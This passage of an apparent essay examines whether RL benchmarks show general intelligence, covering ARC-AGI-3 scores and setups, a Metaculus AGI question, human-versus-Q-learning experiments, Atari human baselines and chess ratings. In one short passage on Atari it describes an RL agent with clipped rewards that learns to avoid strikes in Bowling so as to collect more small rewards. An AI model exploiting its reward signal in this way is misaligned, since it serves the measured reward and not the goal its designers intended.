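*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same. Models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. RL had apparently made good solutions more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. This is still an improvement, because a worker who gets the rota right every time is more useful than one who gets it right once in a hundred tries. The study tested RL as it was in early 2025, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and longer training in more environments may do more.

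The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, makes a more general claim in *ARC-AGI-3*. It says that models that reason before they answer can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says does not depend on knowledge of the field. The contrast is too strong, since most people fail an abstract logic puzzle about letters and numbers on cards but pass an equivalent one about who is old enough to drink beer.

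A language model's success, like that of AlphaProof, which began with human proofs, gives little support to the conjecture of Silver and colleagues about what reward can produce. The sufficiency claim, though, does not depend on where an agent's abilities came from, provided that they extend to tasks outside the test. Pretraining still matters because it makes success on familiar tasks a poor guide to success on unfamiliar ones, so a better test would use tasks that nobody has written about.

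### Unseen games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a test. It consists of 135 original games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and used for competitions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the coloured shapes represent, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough for the player to learn the basics. In RL terms, the grids are observations, and the only clear reward is reaching the next level.

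The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", from the games. They relied only on ideas that nearly everyone has from early childhood, for example that objects persist and things fall. They also tried to make the games differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To limit success by luck, they rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

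*ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.) They received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, and nobody could play a game twice. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

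This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the results that ARC Prize released for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All 10 players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games are harder than the public ones.

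An agent earns credit for finishing levels and for needing few actions. Reasoning costs nothing, however long it takes, because only moves that affect the game count. If a typical successful human needed h actions to finish a level on first sight and the agent needed a, then

level score = (h / a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions makes it hard to earn a good score by trying everything. The foundation also stops an agent on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4%.

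Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent needs 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 34%,

even though it finished the whole game. An agent that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or about 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

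In April 2026, the foundation changed two details of the scoring. First, the baseline for each level, which had been the second-best human, became the median of the people who finished the level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. On at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution, so an outstanding score depended on luck. Second, a level score can now exceed 100%, so very efficient play on one level can make up for poor play on another, though the score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the limit for a level at 115%, but the formula in the foundation's paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only half a percentage point, for people and machines alike.

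A perfect score requires more than the median participant could do, because the median for each level counts only the players who finished it, and in most of the public games at least half the players never reached the end. If AGI is defined by the median human, a system could meet that definition without a perfect score on these games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the four leading models it tested scored 0.5%. Two models that followed, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. Scores then rose very quickly:

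| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last three rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz had reported a slightly lower score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% and that users complained about its faults.

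The two setups differ in what the model retains between turns. In the standard setup, the model's private reasoning disappears, so it has to write down anything it needs later. In the adapted setup, its reasoning carries over, and the software condenses long histories to fit its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game with its memory intact, while no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup. Scores from different setups are therefore not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for setting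 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

The fairer setup depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies' models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But an RL agent, as Alexander defines it, receives the whole history at every turn, and the human players remembered what they had just been thinking. The adapted setup seems closer to both of these conditions, so it seems to be the fairer test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

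Other additions to a model deserve more suspicion. Researchers who knew three of the public games wrote software to help models play them, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports how the software performed in games they had not seen. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. Such software can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, and those ideas help only in games they fit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a system that reached 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. However, they reported the result themselves, and public games are weak evidence because a program that replays human solutions scores 100% on them.

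GPT-6 Astra's success came on semi-private games. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually solved a game. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. However, its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human players received about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

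GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on all 55 semi-private games. If those games were a random sample of the games this studio could make by the same methods, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that the model would fail to get full marks in at most about 5% of them. This is strong evidence about small, turn-based games with fixed rules, but it is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that they require the same abilities.

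### Whether reinforcement learning deserves the credit

RL contributed to these results, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment. Systems with published designs are more informative, although they score lower.

In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a preview competition with a few early games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network with no pretraining on text that used RL to predict which actions would change the image. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, mostly by searching intelligently until it stumbled on a solution. The score isn't comparable with scores on the final benchmark, because the games and competition rules were different. Still, RL without pretraining made some progress, and its main weakness was inefficient search, which the squared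 score penalises.

By the end of 2026, the leading competitors used language models. Faisal reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Another entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how this entry's model tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Its weights did not change during a game, so it learned only through its notes and short-term memory, much as AdA did. In one selected submission, the system switched after six hours to weights from additional RL. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

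An agent that learns a game from scratch by RL and a model that learns it by taking notes may reach the same score, but only the agent is learning by RL while it plays. The model may owe its ability to take useful notes partly to earlier RL, but it could also have learned this from millions of examples of people recording what they have tried.

### What success on the games says about AGI

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is an AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

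The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and 55 games are a small sample of those. The foundation also said at the launch of *ARC-AGI-3* that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It can still look as if the foundation has changed its standard, because the benchmark's preview announcement said that people could declare AGI once an artificial system matched the learning efficiency of humans, and Astra has done so by the benchmark's own measure.

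The foundation's position is consistent because it treats learning these games as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. It accepts a version of the proficiency claim, at least for these games, since it holds that a system is not an AGI if it cannot learn games that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes. The low scores of March 2026 were therefore much better evidence against AGI than the high scores of November were for it.

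The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a similar conclusion when he disputed claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) praises the model for using explicit rules to represent a game, but considers how robust that ability is to be the main open question. He expects the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do better where a computer can check the answer. He also complains that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works.

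Without such details, one cannot rule out that a model has trained on imitations of the test. The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In their puzzles, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. A developer can have a model invent more puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* cites evidence from Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers and was not told which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, it still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

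### Skill that training can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, foresaw this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task reflects prior knowledge and practice as well as intelligence. With unlimited training data or enough hand-written knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, even if it generalises poorly. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

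Chollet's view of intelligence leads to an objection to premise 3, which holds that whatever does well at every task within human reach is an AGI. A table that lists the best move for every position in a board game would play perfectly, but it would be useless if someone changed one rule, and it could not learn the new rule. A similar table for every task that people do would satisfy the condition in premise 3, but on Chollet's view it would have no intelligence.

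The natural reply is that skill at every task would be enough, and under the median definition of AGI, the source of that skill is irrelevant. A hospital manager who needs a rota does not care how much practice the system required, just as patients do not think less of a surgeon who took two extra years to qualify.

The table also fails the condition if learning unfamiliar things counts as a human task, because nobody can prepare a table for a card game that hasn't been invented yet. Chollet's argument therefore weakens the evidence people offer for premise 3 more than it weakens the premise itself. A high score on existing tasks may come from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data, and in that case it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on the next task.

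AdA complicates the distinction because billions of steps of training gave it the ability to learn new tasks quickly. The same may be true of GPT-6 Astra. It needed less experience of each new game than people did, but it had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's definition takes that earlier experience into account, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the new game. A model can therefore beat people on the benchmark and still be a less efficient learner than they are by Chollet's definition.

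It is hard to say how much of this earlier experience should count, since people also start with what evolution and childhood have given them. An employer who wants a machine to take over a new job only needs to know how fast it will learn that job. The earlier experience matters more for predicting where the machine will fail. If it learns quickly only when it has seen something similar in training, it will learn slowly in fields with few written records.

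### A forecasting question about weakly general AI

Forecasters have used a small set of tests in the same way, as a sample that stands for general ability. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. To count, a single system must meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, which means that judges who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a person.
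- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns one can interpret only with some common sense.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and can "explore all 24 rooms based on the equivalent of less than 100 hours" of play in real time.

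The system must also be unified, so that nobody can pass by bundling four specialised programs together. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game.

Montezuma's Revenge is on the list because it was very difficult for RL. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, so an agent that tries actions at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent scored zero. The time limit matters as much as the game, because 100 hours at 60 frames a second is only 21.6 million frames, while researchers commonly trained Atari agents on 200 million, or about 926 hours.

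Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that the forecast was then 2036. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had taken part and the estimate had moved to 17 October 2027. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that, by the count of Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, models had met three of the conditions and only the Atari game remained. He credited the three successes to GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the question requires one system to meet every condition. A single model could probably pass all three written tests by now, since newer models are better at all of them.

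Astral Codex Ten considered the criterion easier than full human-level intelligence, but thought that a system would need impressive general intelligence to succeed in such different areas. That was a reasonable guess in 2021, when no system could do all four and one that could seemed likely to do much else. The written tests have since turned out to require less than they seemed to. By Mollick's count, GPT-3 met one of the conditions, though it was far from generally competent.

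If a model now explored all 24 rooms within the time limit, the result would also be harder to interpret than in 2020. The question limits how many SAT exams a system's training data may include, but not how many written guides to the Atari game. An RL agent that starts from nothing has to discover that the key opens a door, whereas a language model may have been trained on dozens of walkthroughs of the 1984 game and have information about where the keys are before its first move.

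## What human players show about taking part and performing well

The Metaculus question requires a general AI to be good at Montezuma's Revenge. This is an instance of the proficiency claim, that an AGI must perform well in RL environments. A weaker claim is that an AGI must be able to take part in them. The usual reason for believing either claim is that people can do what it requires and an AGI should match people, so both claims depend on what people can do in RL environments.

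### A tournament of secret environments

Alexander thinks the claim that people are RL agents is fairly uncontroversial in the synthetic sense but not in the organic sense. He imagines a tournament whose hosts secretly choose a series of RL environments. A competitor sees observations and rewards on a screen and picks actions. She might face arithmetic questions in one round and an unfamiliar video game in the next. The rule by which she would choose her actions is an RL agent, and Alexander thinks identifying her with that rule is only a mild abuse of language.

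The comparison idealises human competitors in some ways. RL interactions never end in Alexander's formalism, so the competitor has to live forever. People also change, so the same woman corresponds to different agents at 20 and at 60. To settle which agent she is at a given moment, Alexander imagines moving her then to an isolated room, where only the observations and rewards can influence her forever after. Newborn babies and unconscious people do not count as agents. If people have free will, a competitor might respond differently to the same history on two occasions, so her choices would not form a function. A definition that lets agents behave randomly seems to avoid this problem.

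The inference from people to AGI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can take part in RL environments.
2. An AGI can do whatever people can do.
3. Therefore, an AGI can take part in RL environments.

This supports the participation claim, but Alexander says that it does not imply much about AGI. Taking part is easy. A program that outputs 0 on every turn takes part in the arithmetic environment, although it gets nearly every answer wrong. The second premise is also slightly too strong for the median definition of AGI, which allows a system to be below human level on some tasks. But taking part requires so little that a system of broadly human ability would almost certainly manage it in most environments.

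An argument for the proficiency claim must start from a different premise, that people *perform well* in RL environments. Alexander does not grant this, saying it "does not seem like a trivial assertion".

Whether the proficiency claim is true depends on what "well" means. If it means reaching a typical person's score, typical people perform well by definition, and so does any machine that matches them, so the claim adds nothing to the statement that an AGI matches people. The claim is more informative if the standard is independent of people, such as a large share of the best possible score. But people might fall short of that standard, and a machine that matched them would then fall short too and still be an AGI.

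### Twenty people and a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment resembling a small version of this tournament. They gave 20 people and an RL algorithm the same test, a simplified version of one that builds on the universal intelligence score. The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50.

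Each of the seven environments was a small network of three to nine cells. On each turn, the player could stay put or move along an available link. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around the same network. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Both characters repeated the same randomly generated sequence of moves, whose length was roughly the number of cells in the network. Because Good and Evil were symmetrical, a player who moved at random could expect an average reward of 0.

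People saw the cells as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, so they couldn't tell by looking which character was Good. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle meant a negative one. To do well, a player had to find out which character to follow and then predict where it would go. Players had between 20 turns in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, with 350 turns across all the environments. Each turn took about four seconds, so the whole test took a little over 20 minutes.

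The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of numbers, one for each action in each situation. Each number Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the algorithm takes that action, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, it updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The researchers set the learning rate α to 0.05, so each experience changes an estimate only slightly. They set the discount factor γ to 0.35, so a reward two turns later counts for only about 12% as much as an immediate one.

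They also shifted the rewards to run from 0 to 2 and started every number in the table at 2. If the first move earns the worst possible reward, its number falls to 2 + 0.05 × (0 + 0.35 × 2 − 2) = 1.935. The next time the same situation arises, an untried move has a higher number because it is still at 2. Q-learning does only this, with no concept of a character and no search for a pattern in the moves.

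| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's advantage, so people could still have been slightly better or somewhat worse.

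People and Q-learning both did worse when the characters' sequence of moves was more complex, measured by how long the sequence was after compression. The link was weaker for people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this may be because people remembered earlier environments, while Q-learning started afresh in each one.

Most of the simplifications in the experiment favoured Q-learning. The researchers chose α and γ by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments of the same general kind, whereas the people had no comparable preparation. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so social skill was useless. The sample was small. More complex environments and longer sessions might give a different result, but the researchers doubt that these changes would help people, because participants already found some of the most complex sequences very difficult and Q-learning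 benefits from long practice.

A companion study gives some idea of what a high score would be. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) tested several programs for 10,000 turns in an environment with eight cells. Q-learning averaged about 0.625. A program that followed Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell scored close to 0.5, and an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next scored about 0.83. The human scores are not directly comparable, because people had at most 80 turns to learn an environment and use what they had learned. Still, they probably scored much lower than an informed player could have.

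The experiment therefore counts against the premise that people perform well in RL environments, at least when the environments are unfamiliar and time is short. If the standard for AGI were beating Q-learning on this test, the academics who took it would not meet the standard.

This test also bears on the sufficiency claim, because Q-learning matched people on it but is not an AGI under any of the definitions. Q-learning could not have read the instructions the participants received. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that seven tiny environments are not enough to show good performance in RL environments overall. But the universal intelligence score gives most of its weight to simple environments, so a high score may not require much more than this test did.

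Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that their test is probably not general enough, because it gives Q-learning and people similar scores and they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They suspect the problem is the choice of environments. Simple patterns are too common, and even the complex environments allow no rich interaction. They would give more weight to environments where a player can build on earlier knowledge and deal with others who react.

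This diagnosis is plausible, but it uses human superiority to check whether the test is good. If researchers keep changing the environments until people win, the result is no longer independent evidence that people perform well in RL environments.

### What people bring to a video game

The participants had never seen anything like the networks of cells. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by removing the familiar features from a game.

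Their game resembled Montezuma's Revenge. The player had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The only reward was +1 for reaching the door with the key. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version of the game. No one could take part twice. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not explain the goal.

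| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
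| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Apart from the ladder version, these games differed only in appearance and kept the same layout, rules and shortest route to the door. In the misleading version, dangerous objects looked like coins and ice cream, ladders looked like fire, and the key looked like spikes. Visual cues in the original helped people guess what the game would reward. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks.

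When all the visual cues were missing, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, and they found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

RL agents of the time could not solve the full game, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on smaller games. In one comparison, people finished a game with familiar graphics in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. With unfamiliar graphics, they took about 2 minutes and 6,500 actions. The RL agent needed about 4 million actions either way. In other tests, hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as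 many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network relies on visual similarity.

People's results in a secret tournament would therefore depend heavily on which environments the hosts chose. People would do well in commercial video games, which designers fill with cues that people understand. An environment drawn at random from all computable ones would be unlikely to contain keys or ladders. It might also lack space, gravity or lasting objects, all of which were present in even the hardest game the participants played.

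But people learned quickly even without the visual cues. At the rate of play in the smaller game, a person takes about 60,000 actions in 20 minutes, far fewer than the 4 million the RL agent needed for an easier game. A person can thus perform badly compared with people playing familiar games and still learn much faster than an RL agent.

Human expectations can also reduce a player's score. In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid extra rewards in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward on average. The players' guess was sensible and would have been right in most games. An AGI with similar expectations would probably make the same mistake, and that would be an odd reason to deny that it was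 an AGI.

### Which person counts as the human standard

Even when people and agents play the same familiar games, the result of the comparison depends on who plays for the human side. For Atari games, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the standard formula:

normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

The human baseline for Atari games is a professional games tester, and researchers often call an agent human level if it scores 100%, which means it matches the tester's score. The tester's scores come from the 2015 study that introduced DeepMind's Atari agent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them as fixed reference points for 26 games.

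*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first RL agent to beat the human tester at all 57 games in the usual set. Its median normalised score was 1,933%. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher median and average, even though it fell short of the tester at six games and played one of them, Venture, no better than a random policy.

Agent57 passed the human tester at 51 games within 5 billion frames. It needed 78 billion to pass the tester at Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate, but only at the end of the run, so an agent has difficulty connecting the penalty with the mistake. The tester was also unusually good at Skiing.

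Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the tester's scores may understate what people can do. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had gone further and called them a "beginner" baseline. They collected world records for 58 games, estimating some from other figures, such as playing time. The median record is about 4,400% on the tester's scale. The best agent they trained, an improved version of Rainbow, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but 3.1% when the record replaced the tester's score in the formula.

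Agent57's results also look different beside these records:

| Game | Tester | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 if tester = 100% | Agent57 if record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |
| Asteroids | 47,389 | 150,855 | 10,506,650 | 322% | 1.4% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 790 | 864 | 2,739% | 91% |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,203 | −3,272 | 101% | 93% |
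| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 565,910 | 219,900 | 2,216% | 265% |

Agent57 was superhuman at every game when measured against the tester, but it beat the world record in only 15 of the 54 games for which both its score and a record are available, and tied in one. Later agents narrowed some of the gaps. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports a score of about 1.1 million at Asteroids, seven times Agent57's score, from a hundredth of the experience, but this is still only about a tenth of the record.

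World records are a hard standard to meet because a record is the best result from many attempts by many enthusiasts, while the agents' scores are averages. Record holders also often played for several hours, whereas Agent57's games stopped after 30 minutes. Without a time limit, an agent that never tires can break some records through endurance alone. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, their agent was still playing Asteroids and scoring points after 100 hours. They counted that as superhuman, although the same agent had a median of 3.1% overall.

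The rewards may also differ. Toromanoff and colleagues followed a common practice of limiting each reward the agent receives to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring one large reward of 300 points, which the agent receives as 1. It therefore learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down gradually, which brings more small rewards. This scores badly in the game but earns the agent more reward than a perfect human game would.

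*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman agent should surpass people in learning efficiency as well as final score. An agent that needs 41 years of practice at Skiing fails that standard. According to its title, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) cut the time needed to reach human level by a factor of 200. For Skiing, that would still mean about 75 days of continuous play.

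*VISTA* (2026) describes several other human standards that newer benchmarks use. ARC-AGI-3 uses first-time players. GameWorld had two computer science graduate students play its 170 tasks. One was a novice, and the other knew the rules and had practised the controls. AI GameStore recruited 106 people online, had each of them play ten games for two minutes each, and uses the median score. An agent could beat that median and still lose to someone who had practised for an afternoon.

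The proficiency claim is therefore incomplete without a specific human standard. An AGI that scored 10,000 at Montezuma's Revenge would easily beat the tester but reach less than 1% of the record. The median definition of AGI cannot require matching the record, because almost nobody could. Even the tester's score may be too high a standard, since the median person does not test games for a living.

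### People with time, tools and colleagues

A defender of the proficiency claim can reply that these comparisons understate human ability. They give people twenty minutes alone with an unfamiliar game, but people normally take notes, ask for advice, write programs and come back the next day.

Alexander favours this kind of comparison for AGI because he expects an AGI to match even large, well-funded teams. He adds that the AGI may need similar resources, and that a task that takes n people may take n AGIs.

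Tools can greatly improve a player's performance in an RL environment. Suppose the environment shows a random 0 or 1 on each turn and gives a reward of +1 if the player repeats the digit from 1,000 turns earlier, and −1 otherwise. A short program can do this perfectly. A person relying on memory would average about 0 even if she knew the rule, but with a notebook she could get almost every digit right.

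A team can also build an RL agent to play for it. Alexander asks whether people, as competitors in his tournament, can design RL agents better than themselves. They have done so for Atari, where Agent57 beats the tester at every game. He also asks whether an RL environment could reward a person for designing such agents, or whether people's reasons for designing them go beyond anything RL can express. The Atari results do not answer that question, but they show that people with enough computers and expertise can get high scores in environments where most individuals would do much worse. An AGI that matches such a team should be able to get those scores too.

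If people can work in teams, with computers and time to prepare, the premise that they perform well is much more plausible, but it is no longer about a person working alone. The competitor in Alexander's tournament is alone in an isolated room, which rules out colleagues and, taken literally, perhaps even a notebook. A team's success does not show that she would do well there. Likewise, an AGI could match the team by writing a program that plays well, even if it played badly itself. If one such machine scored poorly alone in an environment, a group of them with computers and time to prepare might still do well.

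The team's usual methods may not work in the tournament either. Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 on 256 copies of a game at once, and its mistakes in training did not count against its final score. The team would have only one history in a secret environment, and every mistake would count. To practise safely, it would first have to understand the environment well enough to build a simulator. That may be feasible for a video game, but it is impossible if the first wrong action ends all rewards. Some environments reward opposite first actions, so no team can do well in all of them, whatever its resources.

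The reply also depends on the definition of AGI, because a system could meet the median definition without matching people who have such resources. On Alexander's more demanding view, an AGI with comparable resources must perform well wherever a well-equipped team would. This requirement covers most video games, but not environments where such a team would also do badly.

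## What skill at chess and backgammon shows

Researchers have used chess to draw conclusions about machine intelligence since the 1950s, and backgammon gave RL one of its first famous successes. Three inferences are common:

- People can play chess, so an AGI must be able to play chess.
- Some people play chess well, so an AGI must play chess well.
- If a machine plays chess well, it is generally intelligent.

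These are the participation, proficiency and sufficiency claims applied to a single game, and each has a backgammon version.

### Being able to play

Alexander compares his imaginary tournament to chess, and says we can infer little about an AGI from human chess except that it "should be capable of playing chess". This is his general argument about RL environments, applied to one game. It doesn't depend on the details of chess, so it works equally well for backgammon, whose rules most adults could learn in an afternoon.

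Because backgammon uses dice, a beginner sometimes beats an expert, which practically never happens in chess. One win at backgammon is therefore weak evidence of skill. But a player can show that she can play either game by making legal moves until the end, whether or not she wins.

Playing legal chess moves takes very little intelligence. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranks language models at chess and includes a program that picks legal moves at random. The program has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games against a field of almost entirely language models. Random moves rarely produce checkmate, so most of these wins must have come from forfeits. chessbenchllm gives a model one more try after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game.

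The requirement is therefore weak, but some machines have failed to meet it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, chose a legal move on its first try only 47.8% of the time, although it could have recited the rules. The leading models of November 2026 do so 98% to 100% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, at 98.2%, would still have about an even chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, if its errors were independent.

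### Playing well, by whose standard

The inference from good human players relies on a skill that only some people have. Some people also speak Icelandic or tune pianos, but the median definition of AGI does not require a machine to do either. The median person plays chess badly or not at all, so an AGI would have to play like a champion only under a more demanding definition, such as Alexander's.

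Chess has an unusually good scale for comparing standards. In the Elo system, a player with rating A who meets a player with rating B can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history, reached a peak rating of 2,882 in 2014. Lichess' *Total Chess Pilot 2026* (2026) reports that he was still world number one in mid-November 2026, when his live rating fell to a 15-year low. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) lists Stockfish 17.1, a free chess engine, at 3,653 in March 2026. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1% of the points against Stockfish. They are not quite on the same scale, because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other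 engines, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

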